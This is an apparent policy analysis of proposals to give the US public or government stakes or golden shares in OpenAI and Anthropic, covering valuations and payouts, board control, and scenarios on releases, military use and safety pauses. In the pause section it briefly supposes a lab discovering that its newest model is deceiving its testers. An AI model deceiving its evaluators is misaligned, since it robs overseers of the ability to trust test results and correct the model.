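OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was worth $852 billion, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Five percent of that is $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. At the 5 percent annual payout rate in Sanders's bill, the fund would pay each person about $6 a year.

OpenAI's valuation has since risen. In November, the company was reported to have raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It was seeking $20 billion in total, and the round was still open on December 2 (Pritchard 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*). The table uses $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and, for Anthropic, its May valuation of $965 billion.

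| Public holding | Value | Per resident | Yearly payout per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, March valuation | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI, November valuation | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $111 billion | $324 | $16 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $625 billion | $1,827 | $91 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.1 trillion | $3,238 | $162 |
| Sanders's estimate for all covered companies | $7 trillion | $20,468 | $1,023 |

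OpenAI would have to be worth about $137 trillion, more than 100 times its November valuation, for a 5 percent stake in it to pay everyone $1,000 a year.

Sanders gets to $1,000 partly by taking a share ten times as large and partly by taxing many more companies. His estimate implies that the covered companies are worth $14 trillion in total, of which OpenAI and Anthropic account for about a sixth. Much of the rest presumably comes from chipmakers, whose stocks fell by about a third between late June and early December. If the covered companies have lost a quarter of their value on average, the payment would be about $770.

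The source of the cash is also unclear. Paying out five percent of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell shares, which leaves dividends as the main source. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. The Congressional Research Service estimates that all AI-related investment in the United States will total close to $600 billion in 2026. Companies investing on that scale are unlikely to pay such dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares or pay people much less.

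### Would public shares spread the gains?

The case for public ownership depends on four claims: AI will shift income from workers to the owners of companies, few people own much of those companies, a public holding would spread the gains, and shares would do this better than taxes.

The shift in income is still largely a forecast. The Congressional Research Service reported no evidence as of July 2026 that AI had caused widespread disruption in the labor market. AI could also replace many workers without making its owners rich. If several labs sell similar models, competition may push prices down until most of the benefit goes to their customers. The public's shares would then pay little to people who had lost their jobs.

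Supporters can reply that the shares are a kind of insurance. They would be worth most if a few AI companies captured a large part of the national income, which is when the public would need them most. The shares would be very expensive by then, which is a good argument for getting them early. They would not help a worker replaced by cheap AI that earns nobody much profit.

The evidence for concentrated ownership is better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the White House's *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony* (2026) that 38 percent of American families have no exposure to the stock market. According to Sanders's summary of his bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the eight richest Americans have more wealth than the bottom 59 percent of households combined.

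Still, most families own some stock, and anyone with an ordinary index fund already has a good deal of money in AI. Large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500. The AI labs could also go public, and Anthropic (2026) submitted a draft filing on June 1 for a public listing. A listing would widen ownership but do nothing for people with no savings to invest. A general fund could reach them without investing specifically in AI. People's Policy Project's *Social Wealth Fund for America* proposes one that would hold stocks, bonds and real estate and give every American one share that they could not sell.

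A public holding spreads the gains only if a law directs the money to the public. By default, the income from OpenAI's gift would have no set use, like the income from the government's existing stakes (also discussed in Fortune, 2026). Sanders's bill names direct payments as a purpose but lets Congress decide each year how much to spend on them and on needs such as health care and housing. Payments from such funds can also change a lot. Alaska's oil fund, one of the models Sanders cites, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

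Congress has worried before about political control of a large fund. When Congress created Social Security in the 1930s, even some New Deal supporters feared what the government might do with large reserves, according to the Hoover Institution. Congress restricted the reserves to special Treasury securities, so the program could not buy company shares.

A company's shares can gain value before it has much profit to tax, as Intel's did. Thomson Reuters reported that Sanders told the Senate stock was "far more valuable" than profits.

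Once AI companies are profitable, a tax can raise about as much money as a public stake. A 5 percent stake is a claim on about 4 percent of a company's profits before tax, so Congress could raise as much by increasing the tax rate on those profits from 21 to about 25 percent. Matching Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake would take a rate of 60.5 percent. A tax brings in cash even when a company reinvests its profits, which would leave a shareholder with none. It also applies to companies founded later, without anyone having to decide which of them should hand over shares. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, has called for taxing the companies instead.

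Sanders's office also argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would still bear half of any loss in value, and its payments to people would shrink.

### A public that depends on AI profits

Under these proposals, voters would share the government's conflict between owning a company and regulating it, unlike with the Intel stake. Suppose a safety rule delayed new models and cut the value of the covered companies by 10 percent. Everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100 under Sanders's $7 trillion estimate, but by less than a dollar if the public held 5 percent of OpenAI. Larger payments would help people more but also give them more reason to oppose regulation.

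Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reuters that a government with shares becomes "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public. Sanders's bill partly addresses this concern, because the commission would have to promote public safety and would not have to maximize the value of its shares. But that duty would apply to the commissioners and their directors, not to Congress or the people who receive the payments.

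Taxes also make people somewhat dependent on AI companies such as OpenAI, but few taxpayers see themselves that way. A yearly AI dividend would remind them of that dependence.

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, also worries that a government shareholder would protect incumbents. Altman's idea that every leading lab should give the government the same share would keep it from favoring OpenAI over Anthropic, but the government would still have a reason to favor both over a newcomer in which it owned nothing.

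### Why would OpenAI offer shares?

Altman's stated reason is that a financial stake for the public is the best way to share the benefits of AI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Other explanations, that OpenAI wants political protection or hopes to reassure investors before a listing, are inferences from the timing and outsiders' opinions.

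The timing gives the stated reason some support, since OpenAI had been talking to officials for about a year and had published its paper before Trump endorsed the idea or Sanders introduced his bill. The amount is harder to reconcile with that reason. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that such a fund is either based on hype or much too small to cover the damage AI could do. A payment of $9 a year would make little difference to someone whose job had disappeared.

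Political protection better explains the timing in July. The White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and then lifted them, which showed how quickly officials could disrupt a lab's business. *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, also describes political scrutiny of whether Americans would benefit from the industry's huge valuations. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move". Goldman reported that critics had already called the April paper a cover for avoiding regulation.

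A voluntary gift might also weaken support for a compulsory levy. At OpenAI's November valuation, giving up 5 percent would cost its owners $62.5 billion, while Sanders's bill would cost them $625 billion. Altman asked OpenAI's rivals to give the same amount, which fits better with an attempt to protect the whole industry, or a sincere wish for a larger fund, than with a plan mainly to gain an advantage over those rivals in Washington.

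The explanation about investors is based on timing. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing on June 8. About June 25, its advisers reportedly gave it a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 (PitchBook, 2026). News of the 5 percent offer came a week later. Investors might expect the government to regulate a company it partly owned more leniently, or to help it in a crisis. There is no public evidence that OpenAI had this motive, and the gift would cost existing shareholders 5 percent of their holdings. Investors who spoke to Axios were not reassured and thought the idea looked like a publicity stunt. By September, Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*.

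OpenAI may well believe in a public fund and also have seen July as a useful time to offer one. This is an inference, but it fits the idea's long history and the timing of the offer. OpenAI could reduce doubt about its motives by committing shares to an independent fund on published terms, because a gift negotiated privately with the White House could come with unwritten favors.

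## What rights a federal stake or golden share could give over an AI lab

If the government bought a tenth of the shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, it would have a claim on the profits but almost no control over the company, because both companies have separated the power to choose directors from most of their stock. The government would need special rights to see safety tests, stop a release or keep a lab in the country. The company would have to grant those rights, or Congress would have to impose them.

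### Who controls the labs now

Anthropic has been publicly listed since November 19, 2026, and has five classes of common stock. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it first sells shares to the public, describes these classes, as does Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
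|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9 percent between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

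The Trust is a group of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. It elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold a Class F share, which new stock cannot dilute. It lets them choose the other three directors and decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on.

A tenth of the Class A shares would give the government about 5 percent of the votes, and the founders could still outvote it even if it held all of them. Its votes would start to matter if no majority of the founders agreed, because the founders' Class F share would then follow the split among Class A holders. The Class F share also lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The government could therefore gain influence over time without buying more shares.

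OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the stock but appoints and removes every director. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the memorandum with California's attorney general that gives the Foundation this power. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee steps in, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a stand-in decides whether to release a model.

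Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts told the Associated Press that this gives the company wide leeway (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Delaware courts generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A board could therefore either accept or refuse a government veto on the grounds that doing so protects the public.

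Few people can sue over how the directors strike that balance. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can do so only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Any sizable federal holding in Anthropic would meet that threshold, as would many private holdings, but a golden share with no market value would not.

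### Creating a share for the government

A new class of stock has to be in the charter, so creating one normally takes a board decision and a shareholder vote. Some charters let the board create preferred stock on its own, within limits that shareholders approved earlier.

At Anthropic, the government would normally need the agreement of both the directors elected by the Trust, who are a majority of the board, and the founders, who have a majority of the ordinary votes. Public shareholders could not block a decision that both groups supported. Before the listing, a simple majority of Anthropic's board could issue stock that the charter had already authorized, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But a share with vetoes would probably need a charter amendment.

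If Anthropic added an eighth board seat for a government director, the Trust's four directors would make up half of the board instead of a majority. For the Trust to keep its majority, the founders would have to give up one of their three seats, or the company would have to create a ninth for the Trust.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The Trust's designers had always planned some check of this kind. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an earlier version in which a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the Trust, with the required supermajority increasing over time as the technology grew more powerful. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, a government that had persuaded the founders but not the trustees would now need the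 employees' support as well.

The OpenAI Foundation has the right to appoint all of OpenAI's directors, so OpenAI could not give the government a right to appoint one without changing the Foundation's right. That change would depart from OpenAI's agreement with California, so a state official could object to a federal board seat. The Foundation could avoid this problem by voluntarily appointing the government's candidate, but it could also remove that person later.

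Anthropic reserves none of its five classes for a government. In its IPO filing, it told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also listed possible nationalization among its political risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks Anthropic may have left out a more specific danger, that the government could take control for much less than the company is worth.

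### A gift or sale by the lab

A lab can give the government shares without any money from Congress, but a federal agency can accept a gift only if a statute allows it. One statute lets the Commerce Department accept property given to help its own work. The Treasury may accept donated shares to reduce the public debt, but it must sell them, so that authority would not suit a fund meant to hold shares for citizens. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI has discussed would therefore probably need legislation before it could pay anyone a dividend.

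The directors would have to justify giving away so much stock, and their duty to the public makes that easier. Anthropic has already put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Class N would be a natural model for a gift to the government because it has the same claim on profits as Class A but normally no votes.

A purchase would be much harder. Besides the doubts about whether agencies may buy shares, a tenth of Anthropic would have cost $140 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking before the listing. The 43 federal deals announced by late October totaled about $30 billion. Anthropic also has little need for the money. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Intel accepted the government's terms when it was short of cash, but a lab in Anthropic's position could refuse them.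 Anthropic could need more money later, since it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

### A condition on a foreign investment

The golden share in U.S. Steel depended on a Japanese buyer, because CFIUS can impose conditions only on a "covered transaction". That usually means a foreign investor gains control of an American business. Since 2018 the term has also included smaller foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a role in important decisions. A purely financial investment is generally not covered.

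A frontier lab is probably sensitive enough for CFIUS to review some foreign investments in it, given its technology and what millions of people tell its chatbots. The Japanese group SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's two special shares prevent these investors from controlling the labs. A deal could still fall under CFIUS if the investor received technical information, but investors rarely publish such terms, and CFIUS reviews are confidential. Some of these investments may qualify, but none is publicly known to do so.

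Even if an investment qualified, CFIUS could impose only conditions that address a risk arising from the transaction itself. If the risk were that a Gulf state's fund could learn how a model works, CFIUS could cut off the fund's access or make it sell its stake, but a federal veto over what the lab releases to American customers would have little to do with the fund. A lab with plenty of other investors could also turn down the foreign money, whereas U.S. Steel's shareholders had no other offer close to Nippon's.

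A foreign takeover of an AI lab would give the government the leverage it had over Nippon Steel. But nobody can take over Anthropic or OpenAI by buying ordinary shares, so a buyer would first need the cooperation of Anthropic's founders and Trust, or of the OpenAI Foundation.

### A condition on a contract or license

An agency can write inspection rights, delivery dates and limits on foreign access into a contract without asking for stock. If the agency also asked for stock, the lab could decline the contract, as Anthropic was willing to do in February 2026 over a different condition.

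A lab that needs the government's permission to operate would find it much harder to refuse a golden share. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off. An offer to lift the restrictions in return for a golden share would have put Anthropic under great pressure to accept. There is no public evidence that Commerce made such an offer.

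The legal objection to such a trade is that the condition should serve the same purpose as the license. Under export control law, a veto on moving model weights abroad would plausibly meet that standard, but a demand for a tenth of the company's stock would not. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.) Harrell expects someone to sue if the government regularly demands shares in return for contracts and licenses, and he suggests that Congress decide whether agencies may ask for equity when they grant approvals.

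### An act of Congress

Congress could authorize a purchase of stock, accept stock as a gift on citizens' behalf, or require the labs to issue it, as Senator Sanders proposes. At Anthropic, his bill would give the Treasury half of every class of stock, so it would receive a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The government and the present holders would then have equal votes for every board seat, with no obvious way to break a tie.

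Congress could also take the shares it wanted, but the Constitution would require it to pay "just compensation." Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51 percent would be enough for control and cost $102 million. At Anthropic, control lies mainly in the Class F and Class T shares, which have no claim on profits. Porcaro argues that if the government took only those two classes, it might have to pay far less than $1.4 trillion.

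He concedes that a court might be skeptical, that shareholders would sue and that engineers could leave. The Class F share's terms might also be an obstacle. If the share lapses when the founders no longer control it, taking it could transfer its votes to the Class A holders, unless Congress overrode the charter. A President who tried to take the shares without Congress would be in much the same position as Truman, who lost the steel case of 1952.

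### Three designs

The table assumes the lab has agreed to each design or Congress has imposed it. An "Intel-type stake" is a minority holding of ordinary shares, which the government votes as the board recommends. A "U.S. Steel-type veto" is one share with a list of consent rights and one director. The last column assumes the government can choose a large part of the board. At either lab, that would require changing who appoints the directors.

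| Could the government… | Intel-type stake | U.S. Steel-type veto | Voting shares with board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| See safety tests? | No | Some, through its director | Yes, through its directors |
| Stop a release? | No | Only if the charter lists releases | Yes, with a majority of the board |
| Compel a release? | No | No | With a majority of the board, unless another body can halt it |
| Block a sale abroad? | It could vote against one, but with few votes | A move abroad, yes; a sale to a foreign buyer only if the charter lists it | Yes, with half the votes or a majority of the board |
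| Choose directors? | No | One | As many as its votes or the charter allow |

A director can ask for almost any company document needed for the job, including safety tests. But directors owe the company confidentiality, so a government official on the board might not be free to send a report on a dangerous capability to the responsible agency. A written right to information would be more dependable. Anthropic's pre-listing charter had a similar provision, which required the company to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. A government could ask for the same notice without owning any shares.

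Board seats also give less control than they appear to. OpenAI's directors used their legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The government would have the same problem if it took over a lab's board, because a lab may lose much of its value if its researchers leave for a competitor, whereas a steel mill keeps most of its value if its managers resign.

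### The U.S. Steel clauses at a lab

The government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it vetoes that protect factories and steelworkers' pay. If an AI lab's charter included the same vetoes, some would have little effect and others would have quite different effects.

The clause on moving the headquarters would keep Anthropic's head office in San Francisco but let the company run its models in data centers anywhere. To keep the model weights in the country, the clause would have to cover copying them to foreign computers and giving foreigners access to them. It would then overlap with export controls, but could stay in force after a President relaxed them.

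The clause on financial help from the Japanese government could be adapted to limit money from foreign state funds, which matter much more to AI labs than Japanese subsidies do to U.S. Steel. The pricing clause could stop a lab from selling access far below the market price. That would protect smaller American developers from a price war, but customers would pay more. It would also be hard to administer because the price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly.

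The clause against delaying promised investment would change the most in effect if applied to an AI lab. At U.S. Steel, it requires the foreign owner to invest what it promised on schedule. A lab uses new data centers to develop more powerful models, so a ban on delaying their construction could stop the lab from slowing down for safety.

The U.S. Steel charter has no clause about releasing products, so a veto over model releases would need a new one. The government could enforce that veto fairly well for a model that customers use over the internet, because the lab can switch the model off. If the lab had published the weights, declaring the release void would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

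### A lab refuses a military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

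In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. But in September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reported in October.

An Intel-type stake would have made no difference, because managers accept or refuse contract terms without a shareholder vote. A veto would not have helped much either, because it lets the government block a company's actions, and Anthropic was declining to act. A clause requiring consent for any new restriction on military use could have preserved existing permissions, but it could not have made the company sign a broader contract. The government could still have used other vetoes as leverage, for instance by holding up an acquisition until Anthropic agreed.

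If the government had chosen most of the directors, they could have replaced the managers and accepted the department's terms. They would still have had to weigh the people affected and the company's stated purpose, but those duties leave a lot of room for judgment. Such a board would also have been very unlikely to sue the government. The August ruling came about because the company was independent enough to sue, so government ownership could have removed a judicial check on the government as well as the company's resistance to the terms.

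### A President wants a release that the lab thinks unsafe

Suppose a lab finds that a new model can help people make a biological weapon, and it wants three more months to build safeguards. The President wants the model out at once because a Chinese competitor is about to release one.

With an Intel-type stake, the President could only ask the lab to release a model. With a golden share, he still couldn't order the release, even if the charter listed releases among the actions that need his consent, because he could only approve or refuse what the lab proposed. But if the lab needed his consent to postpone a data center, he could give it in exchange for an earlier release, and outsiders might not know.

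Board seats would matter more, but how much depends on who decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI that is normally the chief executive, Sam Altman. Half of the board could not order him to release a model or dismiss him for refusing, but a majority could. Even then, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could halt the release. How much protection this gives depends on who sits on the committee. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, but the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

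Anthropic's rules are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The Trust can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), but much of its influence comes from the directors it elects. If the government elected those directors instead, no outside committee like OpenAI's could overrule Anthropic's board.

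The Defense Production Act is the government's main way to compel a lab without owning it. It lets the President require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them first. It is unsettled whether the act could force a lab to supply a model the lab considers unsafe, or to remove safeguards. Using the act to force a release to the general public would be even harder, because such a release is not a defense order.

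### A lab wants to pause

A clause copied from the U.S. Steel deal could do the most harm when a lab wants to pause training larger models. Suppose a lab promised the government that it would build $50 billion of data centers by 2028, then found that its newest model was deceiving its testers and decided not to train a larger one for a year.

Under the investment clause, the lab could still pause training and use its existing computers to serve customers, but it would need consent to postpone the new data centers. The U.S. Steel terms let the President refuse without giving a reason. If the President refused, the lab might have to spend billions on computers meant mainly for training, which would give it a strong incentive to resume training early. The clause on closing or idling plants could add to the pressure, although U.S. Steel's version allows temporary idling. The lab could avoid most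 of this by insisting on an exception for safety, but the exception would have to specify who decides when it applies.

A stake like the one in Intel would not give the government a vote on whether an AI lab pauses frontier model development, but a warrant might still discourage a pause. Intel's warrant lets the government buy more shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry. If a lab had issued a similar warrant that took effect when it stopped developing frontier models, a pause could dilute its other shareholders. If the government controlled a majority of the board, it could forbid a pause or order one.

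Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept evaluators working inside it, but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. If the government held the same veto over large training runs at every leading lab, it could make them all wait, so none would fall behind the others. A law could do the same, and would also cover labs that had never agreed to a golden share.

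### What the government can do without shares

The government has already done more to Anthropic as a regulator than it could have done with a stake like the one it holds in Intel. The export restrictions of June 2026 formally covered only foreign access to two models, but Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, 2026). The Commerce Department has since lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic told investors that something similar could happen again. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, summed up the risk for investors as the government's ability to shut the company down.

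Agencies can also stop buying from a lab and steer their contractors away from it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that an executive order then in preparation could require companies to share new models with regulators before release. This requirement would cover the first row of the table for every lab. California's attorney general helped secure a safety committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, though the state owns no shares in the company.

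| Aim | Power that needs no shares | What ownership would add |
|---|---|---|
| See safety tests | Contract terms, or a law requiring disclosure | A director who hears of plans early |
| Stop a release | Export restrictions, in some cases | A veto that also covers releases inside the United States |
| Compel military access | Loss of contracts; possibly the Defense Production Act | A say over managers, but only with control of the board |
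| Keep weights in the country | Export controls | A rule that could survive a change in export policy |
| Share in profits | Taxes | A claim on the company's value before it has profits to tax |

Ownership would also change what the government had to justify. A regulator needs a statute that covers its decision, and a company can usually ask a court to review its reasons. Under the U.S. Steel charter, the government can refuse a request by not answering it. The Constitution would still forbid the government from using a veto to punish a company for its opinions, but a company that had agreed to the veto in advance would find this difficult to prove if the President never had to explain his decisions.

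A charter right is also harder to undo than an order that the Commerce Department can issue one month and withdraw the next. This helps if the terms are good, but it is a drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI, because a list of vetoes written for the models of 2026 might miss the main danger in 2028.

### Public oversight or presidential power

The argument for a golden share starts from the small number of people who now oversee the labs. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". loops noted in October that the trust agreement was not public. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little. On this view, a company that develops something potentially catastrophic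 should not be the only judge of whether it is safe, and government oversight would at least answer to a President whom voters can remove.

A golden share suits that purpose better than a large block of stock. It has little or no financial value, so the government would not lose money by stopping a profitable release. It can be limited to a few decisions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of danger or moving weights abroad. It could also apply before Congress agreed on a general law.

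The argument against such power is that a President would hold it. U.S. Steel's charter gives its vetoes to Donald Trump by name while he is President. A President with the same power over a lab could influence which models the public, the armed forces and foreign governments receive. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". The February dispute was partly about domestic surveillance, which a President has reasons to want even though citizens have reasons to fear it. A lab would find it harder to refuse the President if it needed his consent on other matters.

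Elections are a weak remedy for this because most of the decisions would be secret, for good security reasons, and voters cannot punish officials for bargains they never hear about. Founders who control a lab for decades are even less accountable, as supporters can point out. But one official with a veto over every lab would concentrate power more than several competing labs with separate owners do.

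The terms determine how much of this danger remains. The government could hold only a veto over actions such as a release or a transfer abroad, with no power over investment, military contracts or staff. An independent commission could exercise the veto, with a deadline for each decision and written reasons that a judge can review in private, much like the Belgian energy shares that the European Court of Justice accepted. The commission would protect the labs from the President only as long as he could not dismiss its members at will. These terms would remove most of the leverage in the cases above, but they would also make the golden share resemble an ordinary licensing law, which would not require the government to hold a share.
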